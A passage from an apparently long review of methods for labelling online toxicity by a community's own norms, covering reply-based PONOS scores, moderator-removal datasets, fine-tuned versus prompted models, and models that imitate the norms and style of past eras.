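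Berezin and colleagues describe three variants of the score. PONOS-Net averages the replies, counting each positive one as 1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as −1. PONOS-Weighted gives some replies more weight, for example according to their upvotes or the type of user. PONOS-Early uses only the first few replies, before people start to copy each other.

Suppose a post gets six replies in this order: positive, neutral, positive, negative, negative, negative. The last three come from new accounts, which have a weight of 0.2 instead of 1 in the weighted version.

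| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PONOS | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |
| PONOS-Net | (2 − 3) / 6 | −0.17 |
| PONOS-Weighted | 0.6 / 3.6 | 0.17 |
| PONOS-Early, first three replies | 0 / 3 | 0 |

The post is toxic by the basic score but harmless by the weighted and early scores. PONOS-Net helps tell a divided audience from a hostile one, because five positive and five negative replies average 0, while ten negative replies average −1. But ten neutral replies also average 0, so anyone who uses PONOS-Net should report the basic score as well. PONOS-Early brings back the sampling problem because it discards replies.

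### Negative replies with other causes

The most common mistake is probably to confuse an unpopular opinion with a broken norm. Berezin and colleagues examined posts that received only negative replies but that the standard detectors rated harmless, such as "Employees shouldn't be paid proportionally to profit." They treat such posts as norm violations that the detectors missed. It seems at least as likely that the detectors were right and that people on the forum simply disagreed.

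The measure itself produces this outcome, because the prompt that Berezin and colleagues wrote for a language model lists "disagreement" and "critique" among the signs of a negative reply. Yet in the main text of their 2026 paper, they ask systems to distinguish stress from controversy and majority disapproval. A PONOS score also isn't separate evidence of the perceived violation that their zero rule requires. Disagreement can still be relevant, because some communities treat certain opinions as norm violations, such as Holocaust denial in a survivors' forum. But the replies would have to show that people objected to the post being there at all, not just that they thought it was mistaken.

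A labeller can record the two things separately. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, codes whether each comment supports or opposes a correction and, separately, whether it is toxic. Civil disagreement counts as opposed and non-toxic. The coders judged the comments themselves, so PONOS would need a different second question, such as whether the reply objects to how someone behaved.

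People also condemn the subject of a post while agreeing with its author. Berezin and colleagues told their human labellers to separate negativity towards the subject from negativity towards the author. In one of their training examples, a comment calls a new office policy a disaster, and a reply calls the policy the worst decision the administration has ever made. The reply is negative, but it agrees with the commenter. Their prompt for the language model counts shared anger as positive but has no similar rule for shared grief, so a model might well mark "this is awful" as a negative reply to news of a death.

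Outsiders can change a post's score even when members' opinions stay the same. If a post has ten replies from members and two are negative, it scores 0.2. If someone then links to it from a rival forum and twenty visitors leave hostile replies, it scores 22/30, or 0.73. PONOS-Early would help if the visitors came late, and PONOS-Weighted if one could identify them.

Silence and departures instead lower the score. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members object to a certain kind of joke. If everyone replied, the joke would score 0.6. If half of the objectors keep quiet, only 30 of the 70 replies are objections, so the joke scores 0.43 and passes. The result is the same if those 30 people leave the forum. Berezin and colleagues name outside pile-ups, silence and departures as limits of PONOS, but they did not measure how much each distorts the scores.

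Some replies are hostile because of who is speaking. Suppose 10% of a forum's members would object to a post's content and, independently, 30% would attack anything written by a woman. The expected score for the same post is 0.10 from a man and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 from a woman. With four replies, his post has a 5% chance of reaching 0.5 and hers has a 47% chance. A dataset made this way would label women's speech as toxic because people abused them for it. The 30% is invented, but the 2021 survey by Sap and colleagues, in which more conservative raters found posts in African-American English more toxic, suggests that a speaker's apparent identity affects reactions.

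Replies are better evidence that a post is harmless than that it broke a norm. Berezin and colleagues also looked at posts on r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a subreddit for humour and discussion about Black culture, that all the detectors flagged but that drew no negative replies. Many were jokes or affectionate slang, and 62% contained profanity. Friendly replies from members are good evidence that members took no offence, but weaker evidence about anyone else, as r/fatpeoplehate shows.

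An anonymous 2026 manuscript, which Berezin and colleagues cite as concurrent work, compares negative replies with scores based on the text alone. Its title, *Community reception as a complementary signal to text-intrinsic toxicity scores*, suggests a more sensible role for replies, as a supplement to those scores. If a detector and the replies disagree about a post, somebody should read the post rather than assume the replies are right.

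### Votes, removals and written rules

A living community leaves other evidence of its norms. The table shows how four kinds of post would probably fare on a typical forum.

| Post | Replies | Votes | Moderators | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite but unpopular opinion | Mostly negative | Low | Leave it up | None broken |
| Breach of an unwritten custom | Mostly negative | Low | May remove it | None broken |
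| Insult that regulars enjoy | Mostly positive | High | May remove it | "Be civil" broken |
| Off-topic post | Few | Low | Remove it | Topic rule broken |

Only moderators might distinguish unpopular opinions from posts that break a community's norms, but they also remove off-topic posts, which aren't toxic.

Votes are easy to cast, so they can come from people who would never write a reply. But a vote doesn't include a reason, and the usual score (upvotes minus downvotes) is about the same for a post that nobody noticed and one that split the forum evenly. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) cautions that votes are not a representative poll of members. It also notes that nearly everyone may reject a hostile comment while a civil one divides them, so neither a low score nor a divided vote measures toxicity.

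Votes and replies don't always move together either. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' Reddit posts about AI, found that 34.2% of posts about AI companionship got at least eight comments, compared with 26.5% of all posts. Yet a slightly smaller share of the companionship posts reached a vote score of 2 (37.2% against 40.2%). The gap in votes is small, and the study counted comments without measuring whether they were negative. Still, a researcher who measured approval by the number of replies would rank these posts differently from one who used votes.

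Moderator removals are closer than negative reactions to a judgement that somebody broke a rule. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used the removed comments from the Reddit study that inspired the 2023 method. It trained a separate model for each subreddit to estimate how strongly a word or phrase predicts removal. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56, because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. A general list of bad words would not include this local insult.

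Moderators remove comments for reasons other than toxicity. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games, a forum about video games, presumably because moderators wanted to keep politics out. They also remove spam, spoilers and posts with the wrong tags. Labelling every removal as toxic would produce a dataset that counts discussing an election as abuse. Removals can also make replies less reliable as evidence, because a comment that moderators delete within minutes has little time to receive any.

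Written rules are often too vague to separate these categories. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict comment removals in 97 subreddits. Its average F1 was 0.70 when it was given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when it was also given the official rules. Both scores are poor, since a program that flagged every comment would get 0.67 if half of the test comments were removals, as in the balanced dataset that the researchers built.

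The rules did help in some forums. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, though a model trained on that forum's past removals reached 0.82. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognised common violations, such as hate speech and spam, and that the moderators' more specific criteria often can't be inferred from the rules. A current model would probably do better, but it still couldn't read criteria that nobody had written down.

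It is also unclear whose norms a removal represents, since a moderator may enforce a standard that most members share or one that they only tolerate. Kim and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers judge by different criteria from moderators, and the same could be true of members. Their data can't settle this because they record only what moderators did. Researchers could test it by asking a random sample of members to judge a mix of removed and other comments from the same forum, without telling them which were removed. If members' agreement with the moderators were low, say a kappa of 0.3, the removals would reflect the moderators' norms and be a poor guide to the community's.

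### Reactions in printed books

Seventeenth-century literature, the example in the 2023 paper, has none of these signals. The text of a play doesn't include replies from its audience, so any reaction on the page was written by the playwright. If a father in a comedy disowns his son over a single word, the word may have been a serious insult, or the audience may have laughed at the father for being so easily offended. In the second case, a model that treated the father's reaction as evidence of a broken norm would learn the wrong norm.

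Counting the reactions doesn't help either. If ten characters gasp at a remark, it would get a PONOS of 1.0, but the gasps are statistically a single observation because one person wrote them all. That person may also have needed the gasps for the plot.

Histories and memoirs describe how real people reacted, but the writer chooses which reactions to mention and may exaggerate them. A quarrel that ended in a duel is more likely to get into a book than a rude remark that everyone ignored. Pamphlets that answer other pamphlets are most like a reply thread. Their writers were real opponents, but they wrote to persuade the public and usually attacked a man's opinions and manners together, so it is again hard to tell disagreement from offence.

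To make the detection step easier, Berezin and colleagues suggest giving the model a few hand-made examples from the corpus. For printed books, whoever makes them would have to know which reactions are sincere, which are comic and which are propaganda. That requires much of the same knowledge about the period that the method is meant to provide.

Books have an advantage over forum replies because a narrator often explains why people took offence. Most participants in the tea experiment couldn't work out the rule, even though they could see that the onlookers were angry. A novelist who writes that the diners were shocked because a guest mentioned his host's debts at the table gives both the reaction and the rule. One author's account can't show how many people agreed with the rule, but a historian could look for the same rule in other books.

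## Does fine-tuning on a community's text produce better labels?

The most direct test of the 2023 proposal used a single subreddit. Fine-tuning on the subreddit's text helped a great deal when the model predicted how people would reply to a post, but made no difference when the model labelled posts directly. Most other studies fine-tune on labels, such as moderators' decisions, instead of unlabelled writing. Their results can help readers choose between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, but they don't test the proposal.

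### Predicting replies on r/BlackPeopleTwitter

For *Redefining Toxicity* (2025), Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi collected 401,931 posts and 15,922,851 comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter. They chose the subreddit for its size (5.8 million members) and because its guidelines encourage African-American English and slang, which detectors often wrongly flag as toxic.

The researchers first needed a model to identify negative replies, so they compared six models on 273 labelled replies. Eleven Black Americans had labelled these, but the researchers kept the answers of only four, who agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of 0.48). Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 performed best, with an F1 of 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.74, and two older sentiment classifiers scored only 0.32. The researchers then used Qwen 3 to judge the real replies to every post, and counted a post as toxic if its PONOS, the share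 of negative replies, was at least 0.5.

The main experiment used four versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two versions labelled posts directly. The other two wrote five likely replies to each post, and the post counted as toxic if a second model judged three of the five negative. One version of each kind was fine-tuned on the subreddit. The tuning examples paired a comment with a request for five replies in the subreddit's style.

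| How Llama labelled a post | Tuned on the subreddit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | No | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Directly | Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| By writing replies | No | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| By writing replies | Yes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

In this ablation, a comparison that removes one ingredient at a time, neither fine-tuning nor writing replies worked alone. The untuned model found only 21% of the toxic posts by writing replies, probably because a general assistant writes friendlier replies than Reddit users do. Fine-tuning fixed this but didn't improve direct labelling at all, presumably because practice at writing replies doesn't teach a model what "toxic" should mean in this subreddit.

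That result casts doubt on the 2023 proposal's assumption that a model fine-tuned on a group's writing can detect breaches of the group's norms. Researchers apparently have to prompt the model for the kind of text it learned to produce, then infer the label from that text.

### How strong is the result?

The existing detectors (OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and two versions of the open-source Detoxify) did badly, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.35. But these tools score wording, and the test was to predict which posts would annoy people, so the results mostly show that these are different tasks.

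Perspective's F1 of 0.33 is also hard to judge because Berezin and colleagues don't report what share of the posts were toxic. A program that flags every post has an F1 of 2 × share / (1 + share). If 20% of the posts were toxic, that program would score 0.33, the same as Perspective. If 27% were, it would score about 0.42, the same as Llama's direct labels. The 0.69 would be well above either score.

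SentenceBERT, a much smaller model, is a stronger competitor to the tuned Llama. The researchers also fine-tuned this encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to predict a post's PONOS score from its text. It had an F1 of 0.59. On the raw scores, it almost matched the tuned Llama, with a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual scores) of 0.043, compared with 0.042. Even a simple model based on word counts reached 0.046. An error of 0.042 means that predictions typically missed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

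This comparison slightly disadvantages the model that writes replies, because five replies per post are a small sample. Suppose 30% of a community would react badly to a post. Even a model that imitated the community perfectly would have an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.042 on that post if it wrote five independent replies. Much of Llama's remaining error could therefore be sampling noise, and writing twenty replies per post might reduce it.

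The F1 comparison may be unfair to the small models. The word-count model found only 26% of the toxic posts, but its squared error was nearly as low as Llama's, which suggests that it scored many toxic posts just under 0.5. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but reduced precision somewhat. The researchers don't report trying one.

The researchers also left out the most important comparison. SentenceBERT was trained on the PONOS scores, but the descriptions of the four Llama versions don't mention training on them. A 70-billion-parameter model trained directly on those scores might do as well as the one that writes replies, or better. The researchers also don't explain how they kept the test posts out of the fine-tuning text. If some of those posts were in it, Llama had already been trained on the real replies to them.

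The experiment is decent evidence that tuning makes invented replies more realistic, but weak evidence that they are the best way to produce labels. The experiments also took 883 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Someone who wants to label a large corpus and already has scores for part of it should probably try the small encoder first.

### Learning from moderators' decisions

Other researchers have mostly given models examples of what a community's moderators removed. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) built an early collection of such examples, NormVio, for *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. They searched for comments in which a moderator named the broken rule, then recovered the removed comment from an archive. NormVio contains about 51,000 conversations from 3,200 subreddits, and about 20,000 of those conversations end in a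 removal. Because the moderators gave reasons, researchers can separate insults from spam, which a bare list of removals doesn't allow.

The best fine-tuned BERT model had an F1 of 0.79, roughly 50% higher than methods that ignored the context. Perspective missed 42% of the violations, but only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech, and Perspective wasn't designed to detect other violations, such as a missing tag or an advertisement.

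Telling the model which subreddit a comment came from helped more consistently than showing it the earlier conversation. This is not strong evidence for community-specific labels, because in the harassment category the name mostly helped the model predict which rule moderators would cite. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms in that category, but moderators had removed 106 of those comments anyway, for incivility. One was a comment in r/classicwow, a video game forum, that called someone a "stupid idiot". That forum has no rule against harassment, so its moderators cite "be civil" instead. In a dataset with only the labels "toxic" and "not toxic", those 106 corrections would make no difference.

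*CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2023) later raised the average F1 on NormVio slightly, from 0.765 to 0.782. It fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, to answer a yes-or-no question in plain English that included the subreddit's name, the rule and the conversation. The earlier design scored 0.778 when it also used T5, so about three quarters of the gain came from the newer base model.

Their tests with fewer examples are more informative for anyone starting a dataset. With 10 labelled examples for each type of rule, the F1 was 0.54. It rose to 0.60 with 50 examples and 0.65 with 100. A baseline that always gave the more common answer scored 0.63, so a small model of that generation needed about 100 examples for each type of rule to beat it.

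He and colleagues also left four subreddits out of the training data and then tested on them. The scores ranged from 0.66 in r/LabourUK to 0.83 in r/classicwow. Much of what moderators object to is evidently the same across communities, so a new community can use a model trained on older ones.

Kim and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each subreddit to find its hidden criteria, also compared separate training with pooled training. BERT models trained on one subreddit each had an average F1 of 0.81 at predicting removals, while a single BERT trained on pooled comments, without the subreddits' names, had 0.73. ChatGPT's F1 rose even more, from 0.56 to 0.70, when the prompt included the subreddit's name. It was given no examples to learn from, so it must have learned a good deal about these subreddits in pretraining. Pretraining can supply such knowledge about famous forums, but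 not about a private chat group or a forum of 300 people.

Tuned models also learn patterns that a dataset maker wouldn't want. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Of 60 tuned models, 16 predicted that moderators would remove all 50. These predictions may be roughly accurate, because in 16% of the subreddits moderators had removed more than 90% of the real comments that used the word. But if they were used as toxicity labels, they would mark harmless comments as toxic.

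### A more accurate model can give worse labels

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning small models with prompting larger ones. For each of 15 subreddits, they fine-tuned three small models on 8,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. They prompted the larger models, including GPT-4o, with the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules. The labels from the best small model, Mistral NeMo, matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of the test comments, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

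The tuned models' accuracy varied widely between communities. They were right 91% of the time in r/changemyview, where people debate under elaborate rules, but only 60% of the time in r/AskReddit, where guessing would give 50%.

Tuned models caught more of the removed comments, but prompted models raised fewer false alarms. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test, where half of the comments were removals. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular subreddits are antisocial. Mistral's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of acceptable comments. Among 1,000 comments, 50 of them antisocial, it would catch 39 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 209 others, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

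Cohere's Command R+ had the highest precision of the prompted models, at 85.5% on the balanced test. If only 5% of comments were bad, its precision would fall to about 24%. The prompted model may still be the better choice for collecting toxic comments with few mistakes, even though it misses more of them. A stricter cut-off might change this. In the two subreddits where Zhan and colleagues tested realistic mixtures, their best tuned model still ranked comments better than GPT-4o did. Someone would need to check the flags from either model when labelling a corpus.

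Two features of these tests probably exaggerate the advantage of tuning. Zhan and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, used removals from 2016 and early 2017, and their test comments come from the same months as their training comments, so a tuned model could benefit from having already seen the topics people were arguing about. Both teams also downloaded the subreddits' rules from Reddit, apparently years after the removals, so the prompted models may have applied rules that the moderators had never seen.

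### Does it matter whose labels the model learns?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to a community's norms. The model also learns what the posts look like, how common toxic ones are and how toxic a post must be for the labellers to mark it. To isolate the effect of the norms, one has to compare the same model tuned on insiders' labels and on outsiders' labels.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post has six ratings, some from members of the group it mentions and some from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic. The researchers treated the members' ratings as correct and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

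Before tuning, the model agreed with the insiders on 64.3% of the test posts. Tuning on the insiders' labels raised this to 75.2%, compared with 69.7% for the best prompted model, OpenAI's o4-mini. But tuning on the outsiders' labels also raised agreement with the insiders, to 72.3%, which is 8 of the 11 points gained. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task, and at most about a quarter came from learning the insiders' own view of it.

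Even that quarter is uncertain, because there were only 669 test posts. The 2.9-point gap between insiders' and outsiders' labels amounts to 19 posts, and the 0.3-point gap between insiders' labels and a majority vote of both sides amounts to two. Suvarna and colleagues take these results as a reason to prefer insiders' labels. That preference seems right to me on other grounds, but the tuning results barely support it.

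The posts are also machine-written, not taken from any community. They come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities, and GPT-4o invented the conversations around them. Real members of the groups provided the ratings.

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better if it learns from one subreddit than from all 15 in their study together. They labeled 75,000 comments using votes. A comment counts as valued if its score is in the top 5% for its subreddit, and as not valued if it is in the bottom 70%. The study therefore tests whether models can learn what each community values, rather than what is toxic. Ranking comments from least to most toxic predicted the votes slightly worse than chance.

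The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random non-valued one, where 0.5 is chance. ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, averaged 0.74 when trained on one subreddit and 0.73 when trained on all 15. A much simpler statistical model gained more from training on a single subreddit, rising from 0.65 to 0.69. Apparently a capable model can learn 15 subreddits' preferences at once, and separate models add little.

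Describing the community to the model also did little. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised the score of a tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters from 0.65 to 0.66. Adding the comment being replied to raised it to 0.71. Keeping the surrounding conversation in a dataset therefore looks more useful than writing a careful description of the forum.

The prompted models did worse, partly because the researchers asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, when half of the test comments were. A model that applied that cutoff literally would label few comments as valued, and with the plainest prompts the models missed over 80% of the valued comments. The small tuned language models had F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o with its best prompt. ModernBERT scored 0.72, though flagging every comment would have scored 0.67.

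### Rules and examples instead of tuning

In these studies, the number of labelled examples seems to determine whether fine-tuning produces better labels. The table also includes the images of disabled people that Xu and colleagues studied.

| Study | What the models had to predict | Examples for tuning | Best tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Moderators' removals | About 18,000 per subreddit (median) | F1 0.81 | F1 0.70 |
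| Zhan and colleagues | Moderators' removals | 8,000 per subreddit | 77.9% correct | 65.8% correct |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Insiders' toxicity ratings | 6,153 | 75.2% correct | 69.7% correct |
| Goyal and colleagues (VASTU) | High vote scores | Up to 4,000 per subreddit | F1 0.72 | F1 0.48 |
| Xu and colleagues, blindness | Experts' labels of images | 90 | F1 0.48 | F1 0.50 |
| Xu and colleagues, dwarfism | Experts' labels of images | 40 | F1 0.59 | F1 0.78 |

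The two prompting scores in the image study came from different methods. GPT-4o reached 0.50 on images of blind people after seeing five labelled examples. It reached 0.78 on images of people with dwarfism by answering yes-or-no questions drawn from the guidelines. Any wrong answer marked the image as harmful. Giving models only the guidelines was much less effective, and GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 0.00 for both groups that way.

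The scores for blindness are worse than they look. About 32% of those test images were harmful, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.49, and neither tuning nor prompting did much better. For dwarfism, flagging every image would score 0.55, so the tuned model's 0.59 is also poor, while the questions clearly worked. Copying the label of the most similar training image, without any tuning, scored 0.70.

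Increasing the training set to 600 images raised a tuned model's score above 0.8 for dwarfism but hardly improved it for blindness. The guidelines for blindness cover details such as how someone holds a cane or what a Braille device looks like, which may be harder to see than a missing person or a fairy-tale costume. A dataset maker can't assume that a few hundred more labels will improve a tuned model much.

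Tuned models also handled changes to the standard poorly. When Xu and colleagues added or removed one harm in the guidelines without retraining, the F1 for the *other* harms, whose definitions had not changed, shifted by 16% to 29% on average, depending on the model. With the list of questions, a community can add or delete a question when its standard changes.

For text, the most recent results with a strong model are not encouraging. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) includes a test in which a model must leave acceptable comments alone and name the rule that each of the others breaks. A model that flags nothing scores 50. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 when given only the comment, handling 69% of the acceptable comments correctly but only 41% of the violations. With the most helpful context, it scored 57.7. Newer, stronger models may do better, but they would have to improve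 on this by a lot for such labels to be usable.

Past decisions seem to help more than rules. In the same study, retrieving precedents raised the score of a model called Jev by 12 points and the share of violations it got exactly right from 37% to 62%. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four examples picked at random, its score rose by less than 4 points. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a similar case would plausibly help more than a random one.

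Prompting has its own weaknesses. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tried eleven wordings of the same request and found that the wording changed the results, though less so for larger models. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written policy can never fully control how a model applies it. They are writing about tools such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reads a policy supplied by the user and explains each decision. These explanations are useful to people checking the labels, but a label can still be wrong when it comes with an explanation.

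### When tuning is worth the trouble

Fine-tuning is the better choice for a community that has thousands of past decisions and follows unwritten criteria that rarely change. A large subreddit with years of removals is the obvious example. Even there, the dataset maker should remove decisions about spam and off-topic posts before training, and test the model on decisions from a later period than the training data.

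Prompting a strong model makes more sense than fine-tuning when a project has fewer than a few hundred labels or the community's standards are changing. The prompt should include the rules as separate questions, along with the labelled cases most similar to the text being judged. If the project later grows, the labels can serve as training data or, better, as a test of both approaches.

The results above come from tuning on labels. The 2023 proposal is to tune on unlabelled text, and the main evidence on that is the r/BlackPeopleTwitter experiment. The successful version of that experiment needed millions of real replies, and a historian of the seventeenth century has nothing comparable. The historian could tune a model on the period's books and ask it to label passages directly, but on Reddit that kind of tuning left the F1 at 0.42.

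## Can a fine-tuned model judge by the norms of a past era?

Nobody seems to have tried this on seventeenth-century texts, the example in the 2023 proposal. Researchers have tested related abilities, mostly on writing from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their results suggest that fine-tuning is very good at giving a model a period's style but much worse at giving it the period's knowledge. The strongest commercial models now do better on most tests without any tuning. Almost no one has tested whether either kind of model can tell what people of the time found offensive.

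A model could resemble the people of 1650 in four ways that are easy to confuse. The case of the guest who called his host a Jesuit can illustrate them.

- **Style:** the model can write a letter that sounds like 1650.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information that people had then, such as that many Protestants suspected Jesuits of plotting against Protestant rulers, and it leaves out what people learned later.
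- **Prejudice:** it repeats the hostility of the time, for example by describing Jesuits as treacherous.
- **Sense of offence:** it can predict that this host would take the word as an insult and that a Catholic host might not.

A toxicity labeller has to recognise what people would find offensive. Knowledge of an era helps with that, but picking up its style may not, and picking up its prejudices could even make it harder, because people who share a prejudice often see nothing wrong with an insult that expresses it.

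### Tuning for period style

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had several models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They also trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to estimate when a text was published, and compared its estimates for the continuations with its estimates for real passages. The table gives the difference between the two sets of estimates as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

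| Model | Source of the period style | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914 | Pretraining only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |

The prompted model's prose looked as if it came from the twenty-first century, and giving the model twenty examples worked no better than giving it one. Fine-tuning a smaller model almost completely solved this problem. The fine-tuned model did as well as GPT-1914, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch for about $1,440.

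However, the dating model was a lenient test. It was trained to predict dates rather than detect anachronisms, so it probably relied on coarse features of style.

For a harder test, the researchers picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now see differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another was about beri-beri, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Descriptions of places outside Europe often included generalisations about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage. They then fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on about 200 of the pairs, and had each copy answer the questions it had not seen.

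Three experts then judged whether the answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the untuned GPT-4o-mini, 64% of those from GPT-4o and 80% of those from the tuned models. The experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.554. They said "plausible" about twice as often as "not plausible", and two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²).

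The experts found this work difficult and often had to look things up. Anyone who labels old texts for toxicity would struggle with one of their questions: "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" The researchers also included no real passages in this test. The experts might have rejected some of those too, so it is hard to say how good 80% is.

A new group of experts therefore got a different task. They saw four answers to the same question, one from a period book and three from models, and had to pick the authentic one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and the two untuned models' answers a combined 14% of the time. Of the choices that went to either the real passage or the tuned model, 65% (83 of 128) were for the real passage. That share would be about 50% if the experts couldn't tell the two apart.

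The tuned model imitated the period well but imperfectly. The versions in the expert tests were trained on only about a tenth as many passages as the one that fooled RoBERTa, and more training might have made them more convincing. The expert tests also measure several abilities at once. A reader might reject an answer about Alsace because of a modern phrase, a wrong fact or an attitude that seemed too tolerant, and the totals don't show which.

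Experts can also mistake real period text for a fake. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two English scholars ten genuine nineteenth-century passages and ten written by a model. The scholars mistook 40% to 50% of the genuine passages for machine text. One rejected a Dickens passage because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the age of Amazon, although people used it in Dickens's time. Two scholars and twenty passages are too few for a reliable error rate, but the Dickens example shows how a modern reader's sense of anachronism can be wrong.

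### Tuned, old and commercial models compared

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough comparison, a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. The answers come from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Depending on the question, the model has to give facts, fill in missing text, or write a short passage or a line of dialogue.

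Each question specifies a context. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the perspective of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The correct answer credits Indians. Another answer, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay, and the benchmark counts it as wrong here even though the report is an authentic period text. This is useful because a toxicity labeller also has to represent a particular group of people, not just a date.

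For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the real one, without being told which is which. The answer passes if Claude rates it at least as good. The other 346 questions allow many good answers, so another Claude model compares each answer with several reference answers, both real and wrong. A Bradley-Terry model, which works like chess ratings, then converts the wins and losses into strengths. If two answers have strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is:

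1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

One question asks whether an American army engineer in 1861 thought rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. The two real answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer has −1.65, so its chance of beating the weaker real answer is 1 / (1 + e^3.05), or about 5%. It got 0.16 of a point. It probably did badly because it wrote "until rifled technology matures further", which assumes that rifled guns would eventually replace smooth-bore ones, and an engineer in 1861 couldn't be sure of that.

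The researchers scaled the scores so that real answers to these harder questions average 90 out of 100. Six readers also compared pairs of answers. They agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time and with each other 67% of the time, so the ranking is about as reliable as a single reader. The table shows some of the scores, including those of talkie, a model pretrained only on English from before 1931.

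| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge and inference | Match to the period's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned on period answers | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

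Tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples made its style almost perfect, but its scores fell by 27 points on missing text and 6 on knowledge. Its writing score rose by 10 points, just short of the 11 that the researchers consider significant. GPT-6 Astra matched the tuned model's style from the prompt alone and beat it by a wide margin on everything else. The 2025 finding that prompted models sound modern is therefore out of date, and there is now little reason to fine-tune the best models for style.

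Even the best models still caricature the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong, and they can make female characters overly pious. A model with the same tendency might label nearly everything as shocking to Victorians.

The description of the context also matters. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. But in the study of subreddit votes, adding a community's name and description barely helped. The tasks are very different, but anyone asking a model to label an old letter should probably state the date, the country and the writer's social position.

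### Tuning on unlabelled books

Underwood and colleagues also tuned one model in a way closer to the 2023 proposal. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, mostly on the plain text of 119 books from 1875 to 1924. They measured the probability the model gave each possible answer to a question, and counted the most probable as its choice. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. It also includes talkie and a "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web pages.

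| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |

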